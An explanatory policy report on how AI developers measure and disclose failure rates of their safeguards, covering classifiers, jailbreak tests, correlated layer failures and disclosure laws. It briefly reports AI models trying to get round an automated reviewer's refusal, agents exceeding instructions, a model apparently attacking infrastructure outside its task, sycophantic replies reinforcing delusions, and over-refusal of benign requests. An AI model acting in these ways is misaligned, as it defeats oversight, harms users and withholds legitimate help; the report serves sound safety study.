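# Should AI developers disclose how often their safeguards fail?

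## What a safeguard is and how its failures are counted

Chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude run on large language models, programs that learn from vast amounts of text to answer questions, write, and carry out tasks on a computer. A model that can help a student with chemistry can also help someone make a weapon, and some users are in despair. Developers therefore add safeguards, which are any measures that stop or limit harmful output. These include training the model to refuse harmful requests, separate programs that scan conversations, account monitoring, and special responses for users in crisis.

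Every safeguard lets some cases through. The residual failure rate is the share of cases that the full set of safeguards should have handled safely but did not. The word "residual" comes from safety engineering. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes how engineers in fields such as nuclear power first try to eliminate a hazard, then reduce whatever they cannot eliminate. A "risk owner" must accept the remaining, or residual, risk or spend more to reduce it, and must keep a record of the steps taken. People disagree about whether AI developers should have to disclose an equivalent number, partly because they mean different things by it.

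### Two messages and the layers they meet

Suppose a user asks for help making a dangerous virus easier to grow. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes the layers of safeguards against such a request. A system card is the report a developer publishes with a model on its abilities, tests and safeguards. The first layer is the model's training, which should lead it to decline. If it starts to answer anyway, classifiers may catch it. These are smaller programs that sort material into harmful and harmless. Some of them monitor the activity inside the model while it writes, and when that activity looks suspicious, the system pauses the text on its way to the user until a separate check is complete. The messages also pass through a two-tier monitor, in which a fast classifier picks out anything on the sensitive topics and a slower model, trained to apply the safety policy, blocks the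 high-risk responses. The last layer applies to accounts, and users who repeatedly set off the monitors may face a closer review, tighter limits or a ban.

Anthropic has a similar arrangement, but when a biology classifier fires on Claude Fable 5, a less capable model answers the user instead (Anthropic, *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, 2026). The company calls this a "fallback". Because a fallback is neither a refusal nor a full answer, anyone computing a rate has to decide how to count it.

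If a user writes that they have been thinking about ending their life, a refusal would itself be a failure. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, the company trains its models to respond with care and to point the person towards helplines, professionals, friends or family. Its reviewers gave Fable 5.1 credit for asking users directly about suicidal thoughts, and for not promising that a call to a crisis line would never lead to contact with emergency services. They objected when a reply acknowledged that self-harm can bring relief, even if the rest of the reply discouraged self-harm. A grader has to judge the quality of the reply, which is much harder than checking whether the model refused. The layers also differ. On its consumer site, Anthropic adds standing instructions (a "system prompt") about self-harm to every conversation, and OpenAI has a safeguard that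 combines warning signs across conversations, because often no single message reveals the danger.

### The fraction

Written out, the definition is simple:

residual failure rate = cases handled unsafely with all safeguards on ÷ all cases that called for safe handling

Each part of it leaves room for choice.

Developers set their own policies on what counts as unsafe. Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests into prohibited uses, high-risk dual use, low-risk dual use and benign use, where "dual use" means that attackers and defenders both want the help. It intends to block the first two categories on Fable 5, though it acknowledges that penetration testing, which falls in the second, is everyday work for security professionals. If another developer permitted penetration testing, it would not record a failure for a reply that Anthropic would count as one.

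Even under a fixed policy, the number of failures can depend on what one counts as a failure. Trajectory Labs, an outside testing firm, spent about 74 hours testing Fable 5.1's cyber safeguards and reported 11 possible failures. Anthropic reviewed the transcripts and found that the testers had got these results through requests that its policy individually allows. Four of the sessions ended in a working exploit (a program that takes advantage of a software flaw), each time with help from a second, weaker model. The total is therefore 11 if one counts the testers' reports, four if one counts working exploits, and zero if one counts only exploits that Fable 5.1 produced alone.

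The choice of denominator can change the failure rate just as much. Suppose 1,000 users each hold ten conversations about self-harm in a month, with ten replies in each conversation, and 100 of the 100,000 replies are bad. If each bad reply goes to a different user, the failure rate is 0.1% of replies, 1% of conversations and 10% of users. If all 100 go to one user, every reply that user receives is bad, but the failure rate is 0.1% by all three measures.

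Published figures show gaps of this sort. Fable 5.1 gave a harmless response to 99.9% of single harmful prompts about child safety, but in 84% of whole conversations it behaved appropriately throughout. Part of that gap arises because the conversations are harder, since Anthropic has a simulated user steer them towards harm. OpenAI grades only the last reply in its standard tests, but every reply in its simulated mental-health conversations.

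Reported figures differed even more on how often Fable 5 withheld its full abilities. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes Anthropic's figure that more than 95% of sessions involved no fallback. According to *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems*, the testing company Vals AI reported refusals on nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions. The two findings are compatible because most sessions have nothing to do with biology or hacking.

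A residual failure rate must also be measured with all safeguards on. Fable 5.1 responded harmlessly to 94.67% of Anthropic's harmful test requests without a system prompt, and to 99.53% with the consumer site's system prompt. Adding that page of instructions cut the failure rate from 5.33% to 0.47%, a factor of about eleven. But both runs left out the classifiers and monitoring that Anthropic uses in its live products, so neither figure is a residual failure rate.

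### Hard tests, real traffic and the cost of a break

Developers report three kinds of figure, and much confusion comes from reading one as another.

A hard-test rate is a failure rate on cases that testers chose because they are difficult. OpenAI's "Production Benchmarks" are hard tests despite their name, because the company built them from real conversations that its existing models had handled badly. It warns that the error rates do not represent average traffic. The choice of cases can greatly change the rate. Another OpenAI test uses jailbreaks, which are inputs designed to make a model give help that its safeguards should block. GPT-5.6 Sol refused 5.8% of the high-risk biology prompts in that test, and GPT-6 Astra refused 97.3%. But attacker models had written those prompts to defeat earlier GPT models, so the older model's low score was partly a result of how the test was made. Hard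 tests are useful for finding weak spots and comparing models on identical cases, but they cannot establish how often ordinary users encounter a failure.

A production rate comes from a sample of real users' conversations. For example, Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the company's newer classifiers refused 0.05% of harmless queries over a month of traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5. This is a rate of over-refusal, which means blocking or weakening a response to a harmless request. The rate of missed harms is harder to obtain, because a block leaves a record, but a harmful exchange that got past every layer looks like any other in the logs until a person or a stronger program rereads it. Measuring rare failures also requires large samples. If one conversation in 100,000 goes wrong, a reviewer who reads 10,000 of them will probably find nothing.

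The remaining kind of figure measures the effort, in attempts, hours or dollars, needed to break a safeguard. Anthropic's testers spent more than 1,700 hours and 198,000 attempts on the newer classifiers and found one high-risk vulnerability. The company also expresses this as 0.005 per thousand queries. That figure is the rate at which testers discovered vulnerabilities, not the chance that a harmful request gets through, since someone who has found a weakness may be able to reuse it until the developer repairs it. OpenAI accounts for persistent attackers by plotting results against the number of attempts allowed, and the model passes at n attempts only if it withstands all n.

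Which figure matters depends on who is asking. A parent worried about self-harm would want the failure rate in production. A government worried about biological weapons would learn little from that rate, because the users it fears are too few to show up in an average. It would care far more about how much effort it takes to break the safeguard.

### Why two good layers can be worse than they look

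If a model receives 1,000 harmful requests and refuses 95% of them, 50 remain. If a classifier then catches 90% of those 50, five get through, or 0.5% of the original requests. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives the general rule that if layers fail independently, the overall miss rate is the product of each layer's miss rate, here 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.005.

The weak point is the origin of the 90%. If the developer measured it on the very requests that the model had failed to refuse, 0.5% is simply the result. If the developer measured it by running the classifier alone on harmful requests in general, the multiplication assumes that requests which get past the model are no harder for the classifier than any others. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the exact expression for two layers that face the same input:

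share that passes both = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁) p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two miss rates, and ρ is the correlation between the misses, which is zero when they are unrelated. With miss rates of 5% and 10% and a modest correlation of 0.3, the share of harmful requests that passes both safeguards rises from 0.5% to about 2.5%. Out of 1,000 harmful requests, about 25 get through, compared with five if the misses were unrelated. The classifier still catches 90% of harmful requests overall, but only about half of the 50 that the other safeguard misses.

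There are good reasons to expect safeguards' failures to be somewhat correlated. Many safeguards are built around the same model, and some read its internal activity, so an input that disrupts the model may disrupt them too. Some harmful requests are also hard for any detector to recognise. Alotaibi and Ahmed tested seven safeguards on a small open model under deliberate attack and found no evidence that any pair failed independently. Much of the association arose because some requests were easier to get answered whatever the defence. When they estimated the whole stack's failure rate from its parts, the result was lower than the measured rate in every comparison precise enough to distinguish the two. Their main test model dates from 2023 and is much weaker than current commercial systems, so the size of the effect may not carry over. The algebra still applies, and it also shows that a second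 layer is worth having even if its failures are correlated with the first's, as long as it blocks something the first missed.

Developers know that different safeguards can fail on the same attacks. OpenAI trains its model's biology refusals separately from its classifiers "to decorrelate our safeguards", and Anthropic reports that its internal probes and external classifiers detect different things. The surest check is to test the assembled system. When Anthropic did this with its first Constitutional Classifiers in 2025, advanced jailbreaks succeeded 86% of the time against the model alone and 4.4% of the time with the classifiers added. Those results don't depend on assuming that the safeguards fail independently, because the classifiers faced the attacks that had beaten the model.

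### Missed harms against needless refusals

A classifier typically gives each exchange a score, and the developer chooses the threshold above which the system blocks. A lower threshold catches more harm but also blocks more harmless requests. Anthropic calls the band of probably harmless requests that it blocks anyway a "safety margin", and it made this margin wider for Fable 5 than for earlier models. At launch, the model's safeguards blocked almost every biology query.

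Because harmful requests are rare, even a classifier with a low over-refusal rate can refuse far more harmless requests than harmful ones. Suppose that 100 requests in a million are harmful. A classifier that refuses 0.38% of harmless requests turns away about 3,800 of them and catches at most 100 harmful ones. Anthropic's first system had that refusal rate on real traffic, and *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) lists the rate and the system's computing requirements as limits on the system's use. At the newer system's rate of 0.05%, the number of harmless requests refused falls to about 500, still five for every harmful request.

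A better classifier can ease the trade-off between false alarms and missed harmful content, which moving the threshold cannot do. In August 2026 Anthropic rewrote the rules behind its biology classifier and retrained it, which cut fallbacks on biology queries by about 85% in its tests. The company says the new version still generally triggers on harmful and dual-use research content.

For the same reason, a rate of missed harms means little without the over-refusal rate. A model that refused everything would score perfectly on harmful requests but be useless or even harmful to a person in crisis. SecureBio, a biosecurity group whose results OpenAI reports, measured both rates. With its safeguards in place, GPT-6 Astra failed to refuse 17.1% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, down from 33.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. It also refused 4.7% of benign requests, up from 1%. Whether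 that is progress depends on how one weighs missing a harmful request against refusing a legitimate one.

The policy question is whether developers should have to measure how often their safeguards fail and report the results, and if so, to whom and in what form. One answer is that the law should make them publish the rates so that users and outside researchers can judge the products. Another is that they should report only to regulators, who could act on the figures without showing attackers which systems are weakest. A third is that governments should not require developers to report a rate at all, because the rates depend so much on definitions that they would mislead the public and reward developers for choosing easy tests.

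## What developers publish now and what the law requires

Developers already publish many failure rates, but hardly any are residual failure rates, because most tests leave out some of the safeguards that real users encounter. The main laws on AI models require descriptions of safeguards and reports of serious incidents. The closest thing to a legal duty to disclose an error rate is in the EU's Digital Services Act, which governs online platforms.

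### OpenAI's cards

OpenAI's summary of GPT-6 Astra's safety, *Safety overview* (2026), gives no absolute failure rate for the model's safeguards. It describes Astra as significantly more robust to jailbreaks than GPT-5.6 Sol, and reports that Astra drew roughly half as many flags for serious misbehaviour in a simulation of coding work inside OpenAI. Someone who reads only the overview cannot tell whether the rate of flags fell from, say, 10% to 5% or from 0.1% to 0.05%.

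The full system card does give failure rates, but most are for the model alone. OpenAI runs its Production Benchmarks without system-level safeguards to test whether the model's own behaviour is good enough. It runs its jailbreak tests without the production classifiers. The test cases are also unusually hard, so these rates probably overstate how often harmful replies reach users.

For its fixed set of jailbreak prompts, OpenAI gives 95% confidence intervals, which are ranges that allow for the luck involved in testing a limited number of cases. Astra refused 91.5% of the cybersecurity prompts, with an interval from 88.4% to 94.4%. Half of the prompts came from an attacker program that had supplied none of Astra's training data, so the score also reflects how Astra handles attacks from a source it wasn't trained on. Two cheaper models in the same family, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, refused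 79.8% and 87.5%. OpenAI warns that some of the higher scores for Luna, the smaller of the two, may reflect a broader tendency to refuse requests, including legitimate ones.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) gives no confidence intervals for its hard-test scores, and some of the scores need them. On extremism, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.962 and GPT-5.5 scored 0.925. All seven models' extremism scores are consistent with a test of 53 conversations (51 good replies out of 53 is 0.962). If the test was that size, the 95% interval for Sol's score runs from about 0.87 to 0.99, and the two models differ by two good replies.

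Some tests of Astra include more of the safeguards. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems against attacks, tested a version with safeguards enabled, using 1,810 attacks that hide instructions in material an AI agent reads during a task. With 15 attempts at each scenario, the estimated attack success rate was 8.5%, down from 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also ran its tests for users under 18 with that age group's protections in place, although it again chose difficult cases.

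Much of the other evidence about the full stack does not include failure rates. Four private firms attacked the safeguarded system and found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria, which require a jailbreak to unlock help that the policy forbids while leaving the model able to do the work. OpenAI's own search found further jailbreaks that produced help with writing exploits, and the company added mitigations. It reports that part of its automated testing used an estimated 200,000 GPU-hours, which indicates how hard it searched but not how often an attacker would succeed.

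### A forecast for ordinary traffic

OpenAI came closest to publishing a failure rate for production use in July 2026, with a method it calls deployment simulation. Before releasing GPT-5.6 Sol, it took real ChatGPT conversations with GPT-5.5, removed the last reply in each, and had the new model write a replacement. An automated grader then labelled the replacements for policy violations. Because OpenAI sampled uniformly from the eligible conversations, the result estimates how often the new model would violate policy in ordinary use.

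OpenAI forecast that about 8.6 of every 100,000 replies from GPT-5.6 Sol would violate its harassment policy. For mental health, it forecast about 20 violations per 100,000 replies, down from 30 for GPT-5.5, and for sexual content 70, up from 50. These rates are small, but the service is very large, and every 100 million replies would include about 20,000 that broke the mental-health policy.

OpenAI checked the method by also simulating GPT-5.5 and comparing the forecast with what GPT-5.5 had done in production. The median forecast was off by a factor of 1.2, with larger errors mostly in the rarer categories. That is enough to distinguish one failure in 1,000 from one in 10,000, but not to rank two models whose rates differ by a tenth. Only the changes in sexual content and mental health passed the company's test of statistical significance. OpenAI set the threshold at 10% and did not correct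 for testing several categories, so about one comparison in ten would pass by chance if nothing had changed.

The forecast covers what the model writes before any outside safeguard acts on it, so it still isn't a residual failure rate. It also excludes conversations with images or audio, and users who do not let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. Because GPT-5.5 wrote all the earlier replies, the simulation cannot show where a long conversation would have gone if the new model had been answering from the start, a weakness that matters most for self-harm.

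The Astra card, published two months later, has no equivalent forecast in its section on harmful requests. OpenAI did simulate the GPT-6 models on its employees' coding tasks. GPT-6 Sol received 42 serious flags in 50,319 tasks, or 0.083%, compared with 66 for GPT-5.6 Sol. These flags are for an agent exceeding its instructions, and OpenAI regards them as evidence more about risk inside the company than about its customers.

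### Anthropic's cards

Anthropic gives margins of error for most of its safety rates. In extended test conversations about suicide and self-harm, Fable 5.1 without a system prompt behaved appropriately throughout in 60% of cases, plus or minus 14 points. Opus 5 scored 69%, Sonnet 5 63% and Mythos 5 54%, with margins between 9 and 14 points. These margins are too wide to rank the four models confidently. The consumer site's system prompt had a much clearer effect, raising Fable 5.1's score to 94%, plus or minus 7 points.

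The size of that effect makes it hard to give a single rate for Fable 5.1. Other businesses build products on the model and write their own instructions for it. Anthropic encourages them to add comparable safeguards where users may be in distress, but a figure for Anthropic's own site does not describe those products.

Anthropic's cybersecurity tests, unlike these, score each model with the safeguards it has in service, including the live classifiers. In one such test, Fable 5.1's classifiers flagged every harmful example, so the test is now too easy to reveal where they fail. In a harder one, an attacker program gets 400 calls to the safeguarded model. The program can detect when a safeguard has blocked it and return to an earlier point to try something else. An automated check then confirms whether the attack achieved its goal, so the score does not depend on a grader's opinion of the text.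 Anthropic found Fable 5.1 about as robust as Fable 5.

Gray Swan tried to extract useful information from Fable 5.1 on 100 harmful and 100 dual-use queries, and succeeded on two of the dual-use ones. The overall attack success rate was 1% for one attacker program on one set of questions.

Anthropic also uses real traffic in its cybersecurity tests. To estimate over-refusal, it sampled general cyber-related sessions from two older models, had a language model select the purely defensive ones, and measured how often the newer safeguards would block them. To test whether the safeguards catch people looking for software flaws in ways that favour attackers, it sampled conversations that its monitoring had already picked out. That sample excludes any harmful conversation the monitoring missed, so the test cannot measure how often the safeguards miss harmful conversations in real use.

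Published figures also don't show what level of failure would change a decision. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026) complained in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that the biology section of Anthropic's November 2026 card for Fable 5.2 did not make clear what higher result would have triggered stricter treatment. He was writing about tests of dangerous abilities, but the same problem applies to a safeguard's failure rate. A reader who learns that a system misses 3% of harmful requests still doesn't know whether the developer would have held the model back at 6%.

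### Why the scores rarely compare

OpenAI warns that readers should generally not compare its latest scores with those in earlier cards, because its policies, graders and test sets change. The Astra card, for example, gives two rates for how often GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get round a refusal from an automatic reviewer of its commands. The rate is 5% of runs in the main text and 7.3% in an appendix that OpenAI added 19 days after publication, using a slightly updated version of the test. A regulator tracking that rate would have recorded a worsening of almost half, although the model had not changed.

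Anthropic also changes its tests. It updated its surveillance test for the Sonnet 5 card to keep up with new threats and attackers' behaviour. For Fable 5.1, it replaced its test of covert political influence campaigns with one that counts partial help as harmful. These changes are sensible, because a fixed test would become outdated. But they make it hard to tell whether safeguards are improving from year to year unless the developer runs the old models on the new test, as both companies often do.

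Comparing developers is even harder because OpenAI scores each reply in a simulated mental-health conversation, while Anthropic scores the whole conversation. If each reply independently had a 95% chance of being acceptable, all the replies in a ten-reply conversation would be acceptable only about 60% of the time (0.95^10). OpenAI could therefore report 95% and Anthropic 60% for equally safe models.

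Other developers have made different choices. Google's November 2025 model card for Gemini 3 Pro gave automated content-safety results as changes from Gemini 2.5 Pro, without the underlying rates. xAI's cards for its Grok 4 models that year reported how often the models answered harmful requests, with and without jailbreaks. In 2024 Meta published violation rates and false-refusal rates for Llama 3, both alone and with its separate Llama Guard classifier, so readers could see the classifier's effect. Meta's 2025 model card for Llama 4 described the safeguards mostly in words. The Chinese developer DeepSeek tested its R1 model with and without an external risk-control system, and published the results with its 2025 paper in *Nature*.

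All of these models have successors, so the examples show the range of practice more than what developers publish now. The developers of the Llama and DeepSeek models released the weights, the files needed to run a model. When other people run these models on their own computers, the developer cannot sample their conversations or know which safeguards they kept, and better reporting would not solve this problem. The developer can still publish hard-test rates and attack success rates, but it can estimate a production rate only for its own service.

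### What the main laws demand

Anthropic says its compliance framework covers California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, so the law already influences how developers test and report. The table lists what the main rules require developers to provide.

| Rule | What the company must provide | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Safety framework, summary of risk assessments, reports of critical incidents | Public; incident reports go to the state |
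| New York RAISE Act | Safety framework and incident reports | Public; incident reports go to the state |
| EU code of practice | Evaluation results, description of mitigations, reports of serious incidents | EU AI Office, with some public summaries |
| California SB 243 | Yearly count of crisis referrals, description of protocols | State suicide-prevention office, which posts the data |
| EU Digital Services Act, Article 15 | Indicators of accuracy and possible error rate for automated moderation | Public |

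**California's SB 53**, the transparency act that Anthropic refers to, took effect in January 2026. Its strictest requirements apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They must publish and follow a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks. When they release a new model, they must also publish summaries of their risk assessments and the results. A table of failure rates could meet this last requirement, but the act does not prescribe any rate, test or sample size. It also lets developers redact material to protect trade secrets, security or public safety if they describe what kind of material they removed and why.

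The act defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. A chatbot's bad responses to individual users in crisis would fall outside that definition, however many there were.

Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, or tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The definition has four branches:

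- someone gains access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and death or bodily injury results;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- a developer loses control of a model, and death or bodily injury results;
- a model deceives its developer in order to subvert controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit that behaviour, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

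A 2026 security incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, shows how much these definitions can leave out. The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) has argued that the incident may not have been legally reportable. According to OpenAI, the incident centered on difficult problems from a hacking benchmark called ExploitGym. OpenAI later imposed strict controls on training and testing, and built a new test of whether models attack infrastructure outside their assigned task.

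The wording of SB 53 makes that conclusion plausible. If an incident kills or injures nobody, the provisions on stolen weights and loss of control do not apply, and the provision on catastrophic harm would require more than $1 billion in damage. The remaining provision covers models that deceive their developer, but a model can break into another company's systems without doing so. An incident can therefore be serious enough to make a developer rebuild its internal security without the act requiring the developer to report it to the state.

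**New York's RAISE Act**, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, takes effect in January 2027. It largely follows California's law, but it sets a shorter, 72-hour deadline for reporting safety incidents and creates an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services. It does not specify a failure rate either. Illinois has a similar law.

**The EU code of practice** gives more detail on how developers should test safeguards. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, such as large-scale cyberattacks and help with biological weapons. Developers can sign the July 2025 code as a way to show that they comply with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta declined.

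Signatories must evaluate how well their safeguards work, including under attack, and consider whether someone could circumvent or disable them. They send the results to the EU's AI Office in a report on each model, along with a description of the safeguards and their limitations. The results will often include attack success rates, though developers can choose the measure under the code. They publish only summaries, and only as far as needed to assess or reduce the risks.

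The code's incident reports are also more informative about safeguards than California's. A signatory must analyse the cause, including any way its safeguards failed or were bypassed, and describe related patterns from its monitoring, such as data on near misses. The first report is due within two to 15 days, depending on the harm. The limit for a death is ten days, and this could cover a suicide if the developer had good reason to suspect that its model had contributed. But these duties begin only when a serious incident comes to light, so a safeguard could fail thousands of times without triggering them.

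### A count of referrals

California's SB 243, on companion chatbots, is the law that deals most directly with users in crisis. It covers systems that give human-like responses and can meet a user's social needs, and exempts products such as customer-service bots. Since January 2026, operators have had to maintain a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm, and publish its details. The protocol must include referring users to a crisis line when they express suicidal thoughts.

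From July 2027, operators must also report each year to California's Office of Suicide Prevention. They must describe their protocols and state how many times they referred a user to a crisis service in the previous calendar year. The office will post the data online.

The number of referrals shows how often the safeguard fired, but not how often it missed a conversation that called for a referral. Suppose an operator reports 50,000 referrals, all of them warranted. If 51,000 conversations called for one, the safeguard missed about 2% of them, and if 100,000 did, it missed half. A rise in referrals from one year to the next could mean better detection, more users, more distress or more false alarms.

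The statute requires operators to use evidence-based methods for measuring suicidal ideation, which would provide part of the data needed to calculate a failure rate. An operator that did this well could estimate how many conversations called for a referral, and hence how many it missed. But the act does not require operators to report that estimate.

### The European precedent for an error rate

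Article 15 of the Digital Services Act does require companies to disclose error rates. Online services that moderate content, apart from small firms, must publish a report on their moderation at least once a year. If they use automated tools, the report must include "indicators of the accuracy and the possible rate of error" of those tools. The largest platforms must report twice a year and break the indicators down by each official EU language. This breakdown matters because a classifier that works well in English may do badly in Maltese.

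The article does not define accuracy or specify which errors to count. In its reports for Facebook and Instagram, Meta has used an overturn rate, the share of automated removals that it later reversed. This is easy to calculate from records the company already keeps, but it depends on how many users appeal and how the company judges the appeals. It also covers only wrongful removals, the platform equivalent of over-refusal, and omits harmful posts that the system wrongly left online. The European Commission has since introduced standard templates for the reports, which specify the format more strictly than the method for calculating each number.

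The duty concerns the moderation of material that users supply, so it does not clearly cover a chatbot's own replies. Both sides can still cite it as a precedent. The EU wrote an error rate into law and got companies to file figures, but it let them choose the numerator and denominator, and they had every reason to choose figures they already had.

### Proposals in Congress

Congress has not yet enacted a counterpart to these state laws. Proposals include H.R. 8094 in the House and a bill that Senators Chris Coons, Katie Britt, Brian Schatz and James Lankford put forward in September 2026.

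A separate Senate draft would override state laws on AI. An earlier attempt failed in July 2025, when senators voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill. If Congress overrode state laws without creating equivalent duties, developers would no longer have to report critical incidents to California. A broad enough override would also end the requirement to count crisis referrals. Companies that serve European users would still have to report to the AI Office, which would then know more about the safeguards on American models than any American regulator.

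## The case for publishing failure rates by law

A developer can comply with every American law described above without telling the public how often its safeguards fail. Supporters of mandatory publication want to change that, although the best-known proposals would not quite require developers to publish a residual failure rate.

### Adler, the senators and FAR.AI

Steven Adler led product safety at OpenAI in 2021. In October 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that the company had "mitigated" the mental-health problems affecting ChatGPT users and would allow erotica for verified adults. Adler replied in a *New York Times* essay, which DT Next republished as *Moral hazard*, that OpenAI should prove it had mitigated the problems. He proposed regular public reports on mental-health risks, perhaps every quarter, and pointed out that YouTube, Meta and Reddit already publish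 such reports on other harms. OpenAI had just released estimates of how many users showed signs of suicidal thinking or psychosis, but it gave no earlier figures, so nobody outside the company could tell whether the problems had eased.

Adler wrote tentatively that "laws may be needed too", citing the industry's record on voluntary promises. xAI had published its safety framework late, and Google DeepMind and OpenAI both appeared to have broken promises to release safety-test data before major launches. Adler didn't specify which figures the reports should contain. A count of users in distress would not be enough alone, because it could hold steady while the chatbot's replies to those users got worse.

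In December 2025, the same four senators who put forward a bill in September 2026 wrote to eight companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Character.AI. According to *U.S. Senators Katie Britt, Brian Schatz, Colleagues Press AI Companies* (2025), from Senator Katie Britt's office, they called system cards "the closest equivalent to nutrition labels for AI models". The full letter, in *Schatz, Britt, Colleagues Press AI Companies* from Senator Brian Schatz's office, lists problems with the cards. Cards can come out after the product, they lack a standard form, and developers decide which releases are big enough to need one. Developers may also change the safeguards on a model still in use without updating its card. The senators asked for commitments to timely and consistent disclosure, but not for a particular rate.

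The most technical proposal came from FAR.AI, a research organisation. In *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) argue that developers should test each model twice. The first test uses a version that refuses nothing and measures how much harm the model could do. The second uses the version with safeguards and measures how much harmful help it still gives. Judging the risk requires both results, because a model that answers 15% of dangerous chemistry requests is a minor problem if it knows little chemistry but a serious one if it is an expert.

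They tried this on four models that are long out of date. They had no access to versions without safeguards, so they estimated the models' knowledge from about 400 multiple-choice questions that were mild enough for the models to answer. They then turned the questions into open requests and kept the 39 that a filter classed as unsafe. GPT-4o and o1 both answered 70–75% of the multiple-choice questions correctly, but GPT-4o complied with half of the unsafe requests and o1 with 10–15%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro complied about as rarely as o1 and scored lower on the multiple-choice questions. The 95% interval around GPT-4o's compliance rate runs from roughly 36% to 66%, so 39 requests were enough to separate it from the other three models but too few to rank those three. Their later summary, *Mind the Mitigation Gap* (2025), describes the thresholds used to judge the models as arbitrary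 and the exercise as a proof of concept.

FAR.AI considers the objection that a developer needs only one good argument for safety, so if a model is incapable of causing serious harm, its refusal rate hardly matters. It replies that the rate still shows whether the safeguards will be ready for the next, more capable model. But FAR.AI only partly supports publication. Under its approach, detailed results would go to approved government bodies, and the public would learn at least whether a model had crossed a set threshold.

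### Why supporters want a legal duty

The argument starts from the fact that only AI companies have the data to measure how often their safeguards fail. *We Need to Know More About How AI is Affecting Mental Health* (Mills Rodrigo, 2026) describes researchers who study chatbot users' delusions from logs that the users donate. Two of their papers analysed nearly 400,000 messages from just 19 people. The Human Line Project, a Canadian organisation that supplies some of the logs, has collected almost 450 stories, and its founder acknowledges that the people who submit them are not a representative sample. Donated logs can show how a conversation goes wrong but not how often this happens, because nobody outside the company knows how many similar conversations went well. The company can measure such rates. Adler recalls that when he was at OpenAI, one analysis of a customer's role-playing game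 found that more than 30% of players' conversations were explicitly lewd.

Outsiders can run difficult tests on a model and try to break its safeguards, but only the developer can estimate how often those safeguards fail when people use its service.

Supporters also argue that buyers cannot compare products. A parent choosing a chatbot for a teenager has no failure rate to look up. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Friend or Tool?* (2025) warns that a patchwork of protections leaves parents managing different systems. It asks companies for regular public updates on their safeguards for teenagers, and for evidence that their safety systems work in languages other than English. Publication alone would not make products comparable, because developers score their tests differently. The law would also need to set a standard measure.

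Once a figure is published, customers, journalists and the company's own staff should press the company to improve. A company that must publish its failure rates must also measure them, which may matter as much as the publicity. In spring 2025 OpenAI released and then withdrew a version of ChatGPT that reinforced some users' delusions. The company later admitted that it had not tested for sycophancy, the tendency to flatter and agree with users. According to Adler, a test would have cost less than $10 in computing power.

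The remaining argument is that a company can abandon voluntary publication when its results get worse. Some companies have published less. OpenAI left its forecast for ordinary traffic out of the GPT-6 Astra card's section on harmful requests, and Meta moved from quarterly to twice-yearly reports in March 2026. Neither case shows that bad results were the reason, and OpenAI's forecast included an unflattering rise in sexual content. But the argument doesn't depend on a bad motive, because trends are only useful if the series continues, and at present the company decides whether it does.

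Few chatbot users know that a failure rate exists, so they are unlikely to penalise a company for omitting it. This weakens the standard economic argument that companies will disclose without a law, which Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each worked out in 1981. In that argument, customers assume the worst about any company that stays silent, so the safest company publishes to distinguish itself, the next safest publishes so that customers don't group it with the rest, and so on. The argument requires that disclosure is cheap and truthful, that the figures are comparable, and that customers notice when one is missing.

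### How platforms measure what they miss

Adler's precedent is a good one technically, because social media companies have spent years estimating how much harmful material gets past their safeguards. Facebook, now part of Meta, used to stress its "proactive rate", the share of removed material that its systems had found before anyone reported it. For hate speech, this rose from 23.6% to over 97%. Facebook (2021) acknowledged that the rate doesn't measure what the company missed. A system that removed only one hateful post in a thousand could have a perfect proactive rate if it found that post before anyone reported it.

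Facebook calls prevalence its most important metric. According to Facebook (2019), staff label a sample of the content people see to measure how much of it breaks the rules. They sample views, so a post that a million people see is a million times more likely to enter the sample than a post that one person sees. Prevalence includes material that nobody detected, that a reviewer wrongly left up, or that the company removed only after people had seen it.

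YouTube's equivalent is the violative view rate, the percentage of views that go to videos breaking its rules. Barnett (2021), in *YouTube's Violative View Rate Methodology*, describes the calculation. A classifier scores each video for risk, and YouTube sorts views into five groups: four by score, and one for videos that have no score yet. It samples views at random within each group, taking more than a proportional share from the riskier ones, and human reviewers judge the videos. It then weights each group's violation rate by the group's share of all views:

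overall rate = sum over groups of (share of views × violation rate in the group)

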